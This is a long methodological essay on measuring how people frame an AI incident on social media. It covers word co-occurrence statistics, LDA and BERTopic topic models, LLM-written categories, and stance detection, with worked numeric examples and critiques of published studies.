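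The simplest remedy is a minimum count. Church and Hanks ignored pairs seen five times or fewer, a threshold they called arbitrary. A minimum count would remove the misspellings but keep "Skynet". Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, objected that a minimum removes the worst cases without solving the problem, because the words that barely pass it then tend to top the list. A higher minimum can also exclude new slang for an incident, which starts out rare. *Mapping Discourse Reframing* (2026), a study of Italian posts on X about the HPV vaccine, therefore used two layers. One kept only pairs of hashtags that appeared together in at least two posts, and the other was meant to catch new ways of talking while they were still uncommon.

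Another remedy is to adjust the score. *Two Roads Diverged* (2016) used a normalised version, which divides the score by the highest value possible for a pair with that many shared posts. This brings "OpenAI" and "Skynet" almost level, at 0.12 and 0.13, but the two misspellings get the maximum score of 1. A discount factor from *Dirichlet-Smoothed Word Embeddings for Low-Resource Settings* (2020) shrinks scores based on few occurrences. It would cut the misspellings' score by three quarters, to 3.3, still the highest on the list.

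Significance tests estimate how easily chance could have produced the overlap. According to a guide from Lancaster University, the chi-squared test is unreliable when any count is below about five. In most samples of posts, a large share of the words are that rare. Dunning's *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence* recommends likelihood-ratio tests, which work better on small counts. For "Skynet", the probability can also be calculated exactly. If each of its 20 posts had a one-in-five chance of containing "rogue", ten or more of them would do so about 0.26% of the time. That looks convincing for a single word chosen in advance, but a researcher who tested 500 words as rare as "Skynet" should expect about one such result by chance. The calculation also treats the ten posts as independent, although they could all be copies of one headline.

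### Comparing two sets of posts

Monroe and colleagues asked which words best separate two groups of texts, and divided each difference by its uncertainty. Simpler measures worked badly on their example, speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using a form of the word "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which makes sense, but the ratio for "April" was higher, at 7.4. Comparing simple percentages instead put common words such as "the" and "to" at the top. Deleting common words would have been a poor fix because it would also have removed "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

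Their method can compare posts that contain "rogue" with posts that don't. "OpenAI" appears in 1,500 of the 2,000 "rogue" posts, so its odds there are 3 to 1. It appears in 4,500 of the other 8,000 posts, where its odds are about 1.29 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 2.33, and its natural logarithm, the log-odds ratio, is 0.85. The standard error is the square root of the sum of 1/1,500, 1/500, 1/4,500 and 1/3,500, or 0.056. The z-score is 0.85 divided by 0.056, or about 15. "Skynet" has a larger log-odds ratio, 1.39, but its standard error is 0.45, so its z-score is only 3.1.

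Monroe and colleagues also added a prior, which works like adding imaginary texts in which both groups use every word equally often. The prior pulls small, uncertain differences towards zero. The last column of the table shows the results after adding 1,000 imaginary posts to each group, with the same word frequencies as the whole invented sample.

| Word, compared with "rogue" | Posts shared | Expected by chance | Lift | Mutual information | z-score with prior |
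|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "OpenAI" | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1.25 | 0.32 | 12.8 |
| "Skynet" | 10 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.32 | 2.7 |
| A misspelling found in one post | 1 | 0.2 | 5 | 2.32 | 1.1 |

The z-scores reverse the order, which makes them a better guide to which words are worth examining. But they measure how certain we can be that there is a difference, not its size. In a sample of a million posts with the same word frequencies, a lift of only 1.01 between "rogue" and "OpenAI" would be about six standard deviations above chance.

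### Associations that come from the sample

Even an association that is very unlikely to be due to chance can reflect how the sample was put together more than what people think. Suppose 2,000 of the invented posts date from before 21 July, when nobody had publicly tied OpenAI to the attack, and none of them contains "OpenAI" or "rogue". Among the remaining 8,000 posts, chance alone would produce 2,000 × 6,000 / 8,000 = 1,500 posts containing both words, exactly the number observed. The lift of 1.25 would then result entirely from mixing the two periods.

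Mixing short and long posts has a similar effect, because long posts contain more words of every kind. Suppose two unrelated words each appear in 10% of 5,000 short posts and in 50% of 5,000 long ones. Both appear in 50 of the short posts and 1,250 of the long ones, a total of 1,300, while the formula gives 900. The lift is 1.44, higher than for "rogue" and "OpenAI", even though neither word makes the other more likely among posts of the same length.

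Search terms distort the results too. If every post came from a search for "Hugging Face", that name would appear with every other word in the sample. It would come first in a ranking by raw counts for almost any word, but its lift would always be 1, so it makes sense to leave it out. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the metaphors people use for AI, removed "AI" and "artificial intelligence" before grouping the answers so that the groups would reflect meaning rather than wording.

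Searching for posts that contain either of two names makes the names look negatively associated, even if they aren't. Suppose the invented sample of 10,000 posts came from a search for "OpenAI" or "Hugging Face", and each name appears in 6,000 posts. Because every post has at least one of the names, exactly 2,000 must have both. Chance would give 3,600, so the lift is 0.56, and people seem to avoid mentioning the two companies together. The lift is this low because the search left out every post that mentions neither company.

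### Networks of words and hashtags

Researchers often present many word pairs at once as a network, in which each word is a dot and a line joins two words that appear together often enough. Hashtag networks work the same way. Hashtags are easy to extract, and people choose them to label their posts, but many posts have none. *Social Media Data Toolkit* (2026) built weekly hashtag networks from several collections of posts, including one about Turkey's 2023 election. Broad hashtags, such as the one for the election, appeared with many others that seldom appeared with each other, while hashtags about particular social security demands formed tight groups. In posts about an AI incident, a tight group may likewise come from a small campaign whose members repeat the same hashtags, rather than from a widely held opinion.

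The number of clusters depends heavily on how many posts two words must share before the researcher links them. Suppose that in the invented sample "rogue" and "escape" share 700 posts, "stunt" and "marketing" share 650, and "escape" and "marketing" share 450. If the minimum is 400, all four words form one chain. If it is 500, they split into two groups that look like rival camps.

Published studies set this limit very differently. *When AI Classifies* (2026), which maps research on AI in public administration, dropped keywords that appeared fewer than five times from one network and kept only the 100 most frequent terms in the others. *Cross-Platform Digital Discourse Analysis of Iran* (2026) scored pairs of names by mutual information and kept only the strongest. Its network for one day in February had 19 names and 24 of the 171 possible lines between them. The study interpreted the links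 to Trump and Qatar as a sign of a US-centred outlook, but so few lines are weak support for that conclusion, especially since the mutual information score is highest for rare names.

The layout can also mislead. Most drawing programs treat the lines as springs that pull linked words together, while all the words push each other apart. The program usually starts from random positions, so two groups that are far apart in one run may be side by side in the next. The colours normally come from a separate algorithm that looks for groups with more lines inside them than random linking would produce. It can find groups even in a randomly linked network, and its settings affect how many it finds.

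*Permutation-Based Testing of Topic Co-occurrence* (Forman-Barzilai and Levin, 2026) replaced the arbitrary minimum with a test. The study covered Reddit discussions of three Trump administration policies and used a list of 61 considerations, such as household costs and national security. Forman-Barzilai and Levin shuffled the considerations among the posts at random, keeping the total for each one the same, and retained only the pairs that occurred together more often in the real data than in the shuffled data. If someone shuffled "rogue" among the invented posts, it would appear in between about 1,160 and 1,240 "OpenAI" posts 95% of the time, so the line based on 1,500 would stay. Because ordinary shuffling also mixes up the dates, it would not expose the problem with posts from before 21 July, but shuffling only among posts from the same day would.

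### From words to frames

Even when two words in a post are related, their appearing together may not show how the post frames the incident. A count of posts containing both "OpenAI" and "rogue" would include all three of these invented examples: "OpenAI's model went rogue", "OpenAI has gone rogue and someone must stop it", and "A 'rogue' AI, just in time for OpenAI's next launch". The first blames the software, the second blames the company, and the third alleges a stunt. Denials are a problem too, because "this is not a rogue AI" counts the same as "this is a rogue AI". A researcher can catch the simplest denials by counting "not rogue" separately, but mockery often has no such marker.

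The error can be large. In the earlier search-word calculation, treating "rogue AI" as a sign that a post presents the AI as having acted on its own would be wrong in 29% of cases and would miss half of the posts with that frame. People who hold the same view may also use different words for it. If some write "escaped" and others write "went rogue", the two expressions will rarely appear together in a short post, and a network could make the two groups look like opposing camps.

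A text that contains two terms may not be about them. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI as We Describe It*, collected 62,783 news articles, press releases, videos and Reddit posts that contained at least one health term and one term for language models. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant items, which eliminated about two thirds of the sample and left 21,773.

The published study closest to an analysis of an AI incident covers a corporate crisis, the firing and rehiring of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. In *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy*, Stanusch and Rogers (2026) built a network of hashtags from about 1,900 LinkedIn posts and read ten posts from each major cluster. One cluster contained several visions of AI, including worry about a future superintelligence and praise of Altman as a lone genius. Other clusters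 had little to do with the controversy and consisted of recruitment, self-promotion and talk about cryptocurrency. Stanusch and Rogers could not have learned either fact from the network alone. But ten posts are too few to measure how common a vision is in a cluster. Even if they had picked the ten at random and all had expressed the same vision, a quarter of the cluster's posts could plausibly have lacked it.

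For X, the same study used a network of accounts linked by reposts. It found more criticism of the industry than on LinkedIn, including calls for government regulation and complaints about racism. But the accounts belonged to people at organisations that work on AI, mostly in senior positions, so the difference may come partly from how Stanusch and Rogers chose the accounts.

Other recent studies vary in how far they checked their networks. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026), which used interviews with university students about generative AI, counted words within sentences, dropped those used fewer than four times, and went back to the interviews before interpreting any cluster. *Understanding user perceptions of DeepSeek* (2026) analysed 46,649 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about the Chinese AI model and described the community as fragmented but active. Its network linked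 users rather than words, and its methods section describes only automated steps. It also left out networks of five or fewer users, so the smallest fragments were missing.

In some networks, a line shows something other than co-occurrence. *Artificial Intelligence Competence of K-12 Students Shapes Their AI Risk Perception* (2025) linked the concerns that school students reported about AI in education. A positive line meant that students who knew more about AI were more likely to hold both concerns. A reader who mistook it for a co-occurrence line could wrongly conclude that the two concerns often appeared together.

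### What the counts are good for

Counting words requires no labelled examples and takes minutes on an ordinary computer. The results are easy to check, because anyone with the same posts and settings will get the same counts, and a sceptical reader can read the 1,500 posts behind a number.

These advantages matter most when a researcher compares two periods or two communities. Comparing posts from the last weeks of July and August could show when talk shifted from stolen answers to fooling the automatic scorer. Both weeks must use the same search terms and unit, and the posts should be of similar length. If a similar share of posts is ironic in both weeks, irony will also distort the comparison less than either week's figures. A long list of words still needs a strict cutoff. topica's *Distinguishing words*, a guide to a software package that includes the log-odds method, gives the usual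 z-score of 1.96 for 95% significance. Without a strong prior, about 250 of 5,000 words used equally in both samples would pass that cutoff by chance.

Monroe and colleagues tracked the word "Iraq" in Senate speeches on defence. Both parties used it about equally before the attacks of September 2001. Republicans then used it more, but its use shifted towards Democrats as the war grew more costly. The counts dated these changes well, but a reader still had to know the politics or read the speeches to tell that Republicans mostly used the word to argue for the war and Democrats to criticise it.

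## Do topic models find the frames people use?

With word counts, the researcher has to sort thousands of word pairs into arguments by hand. Topic models automate this sorting by grouping words or posts into themes that nobody specified beforehand. Published studies often present those themes as the frames people use. Whether that is justified depends on what counts as similar in a given method.

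### Posts as mixtures of topics

The classic method is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which David Blei, Andrew Ng and Michael Jordan introduced in 2003. In LDA, a topic is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and a post is a mixture of topics. The method assumes that a writer produces each word in two random steps, drawing a topic from the post's mixture and then a word from that topic. Nobody writes this way, but the assumption gives a formula for how often a word should appear in a post:

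expected share of a word = sum over all topics of (topic's share of the post × word's share of the topic)

Suppose a post about the July incident is 70% "breach" topic and 30% "publicity" topic, and "OpenAI" makes up 5% of the words in the breach topic and 3% in the publicity topic. The expected share of "OpenAI" among the post's words is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.03, or 4.4%.

The software infers the topics from the words in the posts. A common procedure, Gibbs sampling, starts by giving every word in every post a random topic. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each. The chance of drawing a topic depends on the number of other words in the post that currently have that topic, multiplied by the word's share of all words assigned to that topic across the whole sample. Small constants keep every chance above zero. After many passes, words that tend to occur in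 the same posts end up in the same topic. The researcher then has to name each topic from a list of its top words.

In a short post, this procedure has few other words to use when it assigns a word to a topic. Suppose a post has eight words left after the software removes common ones such as "the", and one of them is "test". Five of the other seven words currently belong to the breach topic and two to the publicity topic. If "test" makes up 1% of the breach topic and 0.5% of the publicity topic, the odds for breach are 5/2 × 2, or 5 to 1. If two of the five breach words had happened to be in the publicity topic instead, the odds would be only 1.5 to 1. In a text with 700 other words in the same proportions, moving two words from breach to publicity would change the odds only from 5 to 4.93. Tweets are much closer in length to the eight-word post. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson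 and Evans, 2026) collected 1.4 million tweets, which averaged 24 words, including the common ones.

Researchers can get longer texts by joining all the posts of one author or one thread. But the topics then describe authors or threads rather than individual posts, and people who post often supply very long texts. Even with joined posts, LDA ignores word order, so it treats "the model attacked the company" and "the company attacked the model" as the same text.

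### Grouping posts by meaning

The most common alternative is BERTopic (Grootendorst, 2022), which works in separate steps. A language model first turns each post into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. "It escaped" and "it went rogue" can therefore be close together even though the only word they share is "it". A program called UMAP then compresses each list to a few numbers, and another, HDBSCAN, forms clusters where many posts lie close together and leaves posts in sparse areas unclustered. Copies of a single post have identical embeddings, so a widely copied post can form a cluster of its own.

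Only then does the software choose words to describe each cluster:

score = count in the cluster × ln(1 + average number of words per cluster / count in all clusters)

Suppose the clusters in the invented sample average 20,000 words. "Stunt" occurs 1,000 times, 800 of them in one cluster, and "OpenAI" occurs 8,000 times, 1,200 of them in that cluster. "Stunt" scores 800 × ln(21), or about 2,436, and "OpenAI" scores 1,200 × ln(3.5), or about 1,503. "Stunt" therefore ranks higher in the cluster's description, although "OpenAI" occurs more often in the cluster.

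BERTopic chooses the words that describe a cluster after it has formed the cluster. The posts may be grouped because they are all questions or all jokes, and still produce a list of words that looks like an argument. BERTopic also normally puts each post in one cluster, which suits most short posts but not those that combine two frames, as Marcus Hutchins's comments do.

### Categories written by a language model

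Researchers can also ask a large language model for the topics. A big sample doesn't fit into one prompt, so they usually feed in the posts in batches, have the model list the topics in each batch, merge the lists, and then have it assign every post to a topic. The results are easy to read. For example, a method called TopicGPT produces a label with a definition, such as "Trade: focuses on the exchange of goods", where LDA would give a list of words (*Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, 2025).

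According to the literature review in *Investigating Notable Metadata Practices in PyPI Libraries* (2026), human judges have preferred such topics to BERTopic's on short texts, but the merging step can join unrelated topics because the model works from limited context. This is a serious risk when measuring frames, because "An AI escaped" and "OpenAI let an AI escape" could be merged as duplicates even though the first blames the software and the second blames the company.

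Another review, in *Large Language Model and Formal Concept Analysis* (2026), found no clear winner between the families. People like the topics language models produce, but these are less stable and sometimes include made-up content. Newer methods are also not always better at grouping. *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* compared LDA with three neural methods, including BERTopic, in simulated user tests on three datasets, and LDA produced the best groups.

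### How settings change the themes

Different methods can find very different numbers of themes in the same texts. *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (2026) applied four methods to 3,494 records from the OECD's incident monitor, covering 2014 to 2024. K-Means, which assigns every record to the nearest of a fixed number of groups, gave 3 groups. LDA gave 15, and so did non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which breaks the table of word counts into simpler parts. A version of BERTopic gave 25 and left 377 records (10.8%) unclustered.

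The numbers of topics and clusters depend on how the models were set up, so they aren't facts about AI incidents. The study tried LDA with 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 topics and kept 15 because that version had the highest coherence, an automatic score for how well a topic's top words fit together. It scored 0.44, against 0.42 for 20 topics and 0.41 for 10. The study set NMF to 15 topics to match LDA. The number of clusters, 25, depended partly on a minimum cluster size of 15 records.

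The study treats agreement between methods as evidence that its categories are real, and reports 91.0% agreement between K-Means and BERTopic. But one K-Means group contained 80.4% of all records. If agreement means matching each BERTopic cluster to the K-Means group that holds most of its records, clusters drawn at random would score about 80%. The results for single subjects are more convincing, with agreement of 84% to 89% for self-driving cars and 66% to 68% for facial recognition. Stories about self-driving cars contain words such as "autopilot" and "Tesla" that few other stories use, so almost any method will separate them. Rival frames for a single incident are harder to separate because nearly everyone writing about it uses the same names.

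The study's figures on growth are less reliable. It counts 2,206 incidents in the 23 months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but its yearly totals for 2023 and 2024 add up to only 1,090.

A theme can also disappear when the method changes. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) compared 18 LDA topics with 11 BERTopic topics on Reddit posts about AI in education. Fear of losing jobs to AI was a separate topic in LDA, but BERTopic spread it across other clusters. A researcher who had run only BERTopic could easily have concluded that these communities rarely discussed it. However, BERTopic separated posts about the "LLM" law degree from posts about large language models, which LDA could not do.

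Unclustered posts are a particular problem for new events. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercrime forums, found 122 topics, with a minimum of 10 related threads per topic. It warns that discussions of new AI subjects may be too small to form a topic and may be left unclustered. Software can assign these threads to the nearest topic, but this makes the topics less coherent. Few posts give a new explanation of an incident at first, so it makes sense to read a random sample of the unclustered posts before ignoring them.

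Finally, both LDA and BERTopic involve chance. UMAP's documentation says that results can differ between runs, though the differences should be fairly small, and that users can fix the random seed, the number that determines all the random choices. The study of OECD records used the seed 42 throughout, which lets others reproduce its themes exactly but doesn't show that a different seed would have produced the same ones. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025), which draws on 1,140 runs of BERTopic, warns against assuming that the output is a correct summary of the data. Running a model ten times and reporting only the themes that recur takes little computing and would remove the themes that depend most on chance.

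### Scores that disagree with readers

*Reading Tea Leaves* (Chang, Gerrish and colleagues, 2009) found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes had topics that made less sense to people. Researchers therefore can't rely on prediction scores alone to pick a model, although developers first judged topic models that way. The study showed people the top words of a topic with one word added from elsewhere and asked them to find the intruder. In a list such as "painting, painter, literary, poems, casualties", the intruder "casualties" is easy to spot, but if the topic is a jumble, people can only guess.

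Developers then turned to coherence scores, most often the normalised mutual information described earlier, averaged over pairs of a topic's top words. These scores agreed reasonably well with human judgement for older models, but developers kept using them for neural models without checking whether the agreement still held. *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 papers on new neural models and found that none included a systematic human evaluation.

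One study trained LDA and two neural models on Wikipedia and *New York Times* articles, with 50 topics per model, and had at least 15 people judge each topic it tested. D-VAE, one of the neural models, scored clearly highest on coherence. People were slightly better at spotting words that didn't belong in D-VAE's topics, but they rated LDA's topics higher. In simulated comparisons, even the best automatic score indicated a winner about a fifth of the time when people saw no meaningful difference. For normalised mutual information, the figure was 31% to 48%.

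One reason was that the score favoured obscure words. People knew the words in LDA's topics more than 90% of the time, but those in D-VAE's topics only about 70% of the time. The same weakness put misspellings at the top of the list of word pairs.

The human tests had faults too. One topic, with the words "bedroom", "bath", "taxes" and "broker", accurately described the newspaper's property listings, but only 23% of people found the intruder word in it. Someone who had read the listings would have recognised the topic, so the best judge of a topic is probably someone who knows the posts.

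Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2022), in *Are Neural Topic Models Broken?*, tested whether repeated runs give the same topics. They ran LDA and four neural models ten times per setting, each time with different technical options, on 14,000 Wikipedia articles and 32,000 summaries of US bills. With 50 topics and the larger of two vocabularies, the average distance between runs on the bills was 0.33 for LDA and 0.55 to 0.81 for the neural models, where 0 means identical topics. LDA's groups were also the closest match to categories made by people in most comparisons, though the match was still loose, at 0.22 to 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining a model's ten runs gave a better match than its median run in 97% of cases.

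These experiments used long, edited texts and did not include BERTopic, so they don't show which method is best for posts. But they are a strong reason not to choose a model by a small difference in coherence. The choice of 15 topics for the OECD records was based on a difference of 0.02.

### Maps of AI discussion

An exploratory analysis of how Reddit users discuss AI safety started with 7,178 posts from 29 January to 1 March 2026. It removed off-topic communities by hand and clustered the remaining 6,374 posts with embeddings, UMAP and HDBSCAN. It found 23 interpretable themes, including job losses, regulation, broken trust in AI companies and whether AI could be a person. The largest theme contained about 10% of the posts, and the analysis concluded that there was no single debate about AI safety.

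The discussion may really divide into separate subjects, but the collection method made that result likely. The posts came from 40 search terms, among them "AI replace jobs", "EU AI Act" and "red teaming LLM" (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and searching for separate subjects will produce separate clusters. The next step, coding framing separately from the clusters, is more useful. People labelled posts first, then compared their labels with those of a language model that had not seen theirs. Two clusters about AI and work were framed differently. One was about machines replacing workers across the economy, and the other was about the frustration of getting a CV past hiring software.

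Anthis and colleagues used a much larger sample of 371,312 news articles and 1,391,195 tweets from verified accounts. They gave each word a position based on the words it appears near, then looked for a limited set of directions from which they could rebuild all these positions. They treated each direction as a topic and described it by its nearest words. For a Twitter topic they named "Existential Risk", these included "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out".

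They call these topics "atomic frames" but describe them as only building blocks. In their example, an entrepreneur might link the topic of AI chips to a new industrial revolution, and a critic might link it to fear. The five words for "Existential Risk" are ambiguous in the same way, since both people who expect a machine takeover and people who mock the idea use them. The topics were still useful for comparing sources. News articles focused relatively more on components of AI systems, such as smart-home devices, and tweets focused more on issues, such as European law.

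Frames in the fuller sense came mostly from 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. Anthis and colleagues identified three debates: whether experts design AI from the top down or its abilities emerge from data and computing power, whether AI is a tool or more like a coworker, and whether to slow its development down or speed it up. These positions contain judgements and remedies, as Entman's definition of a frame requires, and lists of nearest words would not have revealed them. But the interviewers used early versions of the topics as prompts, so the interviews don't independently confirm the topics. The participants were also professionals whom the lead researcher found through LinkedIn events, and the public's debates may be quite different.

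### Google's study of AI harms on Reddit

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of this kind, uses a language model at every stage. The team, most of them at Google, wanted to detect new harms from AI faster than incident databases or expert reviews can. They collected about 5.7 million posts from 1,000 Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026, then used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite to flag the roughly 575,000 that described a harm or a serious worry about AI. They excluded posts of fewer than 50 words. They also excluded comments, because their data covered them only partly.

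The model next recorded six features of each flagged post, such as who was harmed and how severe the author thought it was, and wrote a summary of two or three sentences. From the summaries it extracted 1.6 million short concepts, for example "API token leaks". It merged these repeatedly in batches of 200, which left 43,000. The researchers put the 20,000 most common into a single prompt and asked for a two-level hierarchy. The result had 12 categories and 47 subcategories, and the model then assigned each post to every one that clearly fitted. The whole analysis cost $3,515.

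User frustration was the largest category (45% of the posts), followed by hallucinations and other errors (16%) and psychological distress (14%). A post can be in several categories, and many frustrated users also reported something else. The subcategories are more informative than this ranking. For example, four subcategories of privacy harm, with 74,000 posts between them, separately covered leaks of personal data, leaks of company secrets, training on people's data without consent, and surveillance.

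Rowe and colleagues had two researchers check each stage. The summaries were factually right in 93 of 100 cases and included the main harm in 96. For the final categories, the two researchers checked 129 labels on 60 posts and found 89.2% correct. Before discussing the cases, they had agreed only 71.7% of the time. They did not check for labels the model had left out, so a category's total may be too low.

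They also compared their list with the AI Risk Repository from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which experts had compiled from published research. Their categories fully covered 13 of its 24 risks, partly covered 8 and missed 3, including concentration of power. Some posts discussed the missed risks, but too few to form a separate category. They found other harms that the MIT list lacks, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion.

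That grief is also their best example of how quickly effects appear in the data. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, expressed it. Weekly counts rose sharply in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 and at first withdrew GPT-4o, and again in February 2026, when it retired GPT-4o permanently. Smaller rises followed changes at Character.AI, which offers chatbot companions. Rowe and colleagues say the effects were visible in the data within days. The dates show how quickly people complained, but the researchers found the pattern afterwards, using a category built from posts that included the complaints. It is less clear whether anyone would have spotted the pattern in the first week and could have used it to predict anything.

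The long-term trends are weaker evidence than the spikes. The researchers chose the 1,000 communities for their high share of harm posts in May and June 2026 and then looked at the same communities back to January 2025. This favoured communities that had recently become worried about AI, so harm posts would probably have increased over the 18 months even if Reddit as a whole had not changed.

The shape of the hierarchy also seems to come more from the model than from the posts. The prompt allowed two to eight subcategories per category, but eleven of the twelve categories have exactly four, and the other has three. More than half of the merged concepts were left out of the final prompt because they were too rare, which is a drawback in a system for finding new harms. The researchers acknowledge that comparing taxonomies from different models and prompts would show how much of theirs comes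 from the posts.

### How many harm posts did the filter miss?

All the percentages depend on the first step, the filter that flagged 575,000 posts. Two researchers tested it by reviewing 50 flagged posts and 50 unflagged ones. Rowe and colleagues report a precision of 0.70, meaning that 35 of the 50 flagged posts described a harm. Their reported recall of 0.97 and accuracy of 0.84 imply that one of the unflagged posts also described a harm, so the filter flagged 35 of the 36 posts that did.

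That recall comes from a sample in which half the posts were flagged. In the full data only about a tenth were, so each unflagged post in the check stands for about nine times as many posts as each flagged one. The table scales up the results to account for this, using a calculation made for this report rather than taken from the study.

| Result of the check | In the sample | Scaled to 5.7 million posts |
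|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and describes a harm | 35 of 50 | 402,500 |
| Flagged, but does not | 15 of 50 | 172,500 |
| Not flagged, but describes a harm | 1 of 50 | 102,500 |
| Not flagged, and does not | 49 of 50 | 5,022,500 |

Recall is then 402,500 / (402,500 + 102,500), or about 0.80. The filter would have missed about one harm post in five rather than one in 36.

The new figure is very uncertain because it rests on a single missed post. Recall would have been 1.00 with no misses among the 50, and 0.66 with two. A 95% confidence interval for one miss in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 10.6%, which corresponds to recall between 0.99 and 0.42. Checking 1,000 unflagged posts would have narrowed this range considerably.

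The number of posts the filter ran on is also uncertain. Rowe and colleagues list 5,754,505 runs of the filter in their table of costs, which suggests that the 5.7 million posts they report had already passed the 50-word minimum. But they write that they collected 5.7 million posts and then applied the minimum, so the filter may have run on fewer. If the minimum had removed half of them, recall would be about 0.90.

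A recall of 0.80 would hardly change the categories' shares if the missed posts resembled the others, but one missed post is too few to tell whether they did. The 172,500 wrongly flagged posts may matter more. The researchers relied on the later category assignment to remove them, but that step could easily have put many of them in the broad category of user frustration instead.

### Topics and frames

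None of these methods is designed to find frames. LDA groups words that occur in the same posts, BERTopic groups posts with similar meanings, and a language model groups posts according to its prompt. When posts cover many subjects, the strongest pattern is usually the subject. When they all cover the same incident, the strongest pattern may be a frame, but it may also be a joke, a headline or a detail of the story.

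Suppose a model finds a cluster of 2,200 posts in the invented sample whose top words are "marketing", "hype" and "stunt". The researcher calls it the stunt frame and reports that 22% of posts use it. A careful reader would find that 1,800 of these posts allege a stunt and that the rest mock the idea or discuss OpenAI's advertising. Another 1,200 posts that allege a stunt are in other clusters because they are mostly about the test or Hugging Face, so the frame's true share is 30%. As a measure of the frame, the cluster has a precision of 1,800 / 2,200, or 82%, and a recall of 1,800 / 3,000, or 60%.

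Google's categories would probably divide posts about the July incident in a similar way, though the data end two weeks before it. Posts saying that the AI had gone rogue and posts blaming OpenAI for not supervising it would both fit the subcategory for runaway agents. Posts alleging a stunt would fit the one for misleading claims and hype. The categories would therefore separate the stunt frame from the other two but merge those two, even though they disagree about who was responsible. The six features the model recorded would not distinguish those two either, since none is about blame.

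Researchers who already know which distinction matters can label posts for it directly. Drexel University's *What Do People Really Think About Generative AI?* describes a study that labelled more than 230,000 Reddit posts for trust and distrust. It found trust in 31%, distrust in 26%, both in 1% and neither in 41%. A topic model would more likely have grouped the same posts by what people used AI for, mixing trust and distrust in every topic. But a study with preset labels can't find an attitude that its designers didn't think of.

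Topic models are most useful near the start of a study, when a researcher doesn't yet know what people are talking about. The researcher can then read 50 random posts from each cluster, and 50 assigned to no cluster, to see which frames are present and whether any cluster consists mainly of one frame.

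## Can software tell what position a post takes?

A researcher who knows which positions people take still has to count how many posts take each one, and with thousands of posts that usually requires software. The simplest kind measures sentiment. A page on the link-sharing site Digg about the July break-in summed up the reaction as "Positive 100%", but the only reaction visible on the page praised a guest's hairstyle. The software probably judged the tone of that comment correctly, but the figure doesn't show what people thought of the incident.

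### Tone and position

Simple sentiment programs look up each word in a dictionary that scores words as positive or negative, then add up the scores. This works fairly well for film reviews, because people who write warmly about a film usually liked it, but much less well for political arguments, where people often support one side by attacking the other.

Tweets about the 2018 nomination of Brett Kavanaugh to the US Supreme Court are an extreme case of tone not indicating position. Supporters were angry about the delays and opponents were angry about the nominee, so most tweets on both sides were negative. In a hand-labelled sample, the correlation between tone and position was only 0.03. In tweets about the 2017 Women's March, a negative tweet was more likely to support the march than to oppose it, because many supporters wrote about what they were protesting against.

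Better software doesn't solve this problem. Researchers often rate classifiers by their F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score combines precision and recall, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The cluster of stunt posts in the topic model example, with a precision of 82% and a recall of 60%, would score 0.69. A language model trained to recognise tone in the Kavanaugh tweets scored 0.95 on tone but did little better than chance at recognising who supported the nomination. The same kind of model scored 0.94 on position when it was trained on tweets labelled for position.

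### Choosing a target and writing the rules

Stance detection identifies a post's position on a chosen target, and one post can take different positions on different targets. In the invented post "Lovely advert, OpenAI. Pass the shutdown bill anyway," the author supports the bill, opposes OpenAI, and agrees with the claim that the incident was a publicity stunt. Researchers can count the posts that use a frame by making a claim like this the target.

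The claim needs exact wording. Some people might think OpenAI invented the break-in, while others, like Marcus Hutchins, thought it was real but the announcement was a PR exercise. The researcher has to write down whether both views count as alleging a stunt. The rules should also cover posts like "Isn't this just marketing?", which may be an accusation or a sincere question.

People then apply the rules to a random set of posts, the validation sample, and the researcher compares their labels with the classifier's. It's best to set some of these posts aside for a final test, because a prompt repeatedly adjusted to fit 200 particular posts will look more accurate on those posts than it is on the rest.

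The coders also need to be compared with each other. Suppose two people independently label 500 random posts from the invented sample of 10,000. Each finds 150 posts that allege a stunt, but only 110 of these are the same posts. They agree that another 310 posts don't allege one, so they agree on 420 of the 500, or 84%. Some of that agreement is luck. Two people who each flagged 30% of the posts at random would agree on 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of them. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

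kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.62

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Kappa differs most from the simple percentage of agreement when a position is rare. If each coder had flagged only 15 posts, with five in common, they would have agreed on 96% of the posts, but kappa would have been 0.31.

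### From training examples to instructions

Stance detection became a standard task in 2016, when the organisers of SemEval, a series of competitions in language processing, asked teams to write programs that labelled tweets as for a target, against it or neither. The targets included Hillary Clinton and atheism. *SICI* (Niu and Zhang, 2026) explains that the official score averages the F1 for "favour" and "against" and leaves out "none", so that a program can't do well by labelling most tweets "none". The best score was 67.8 out of 100 on targets for which the programs had labelled tweets to learn from, and 56.3 on Donald Trump, for whom the organisers provided no labelled tweets. Anyone studying a new AI incident faces this harder version of the task, because nobody has labelled posts about it yet.

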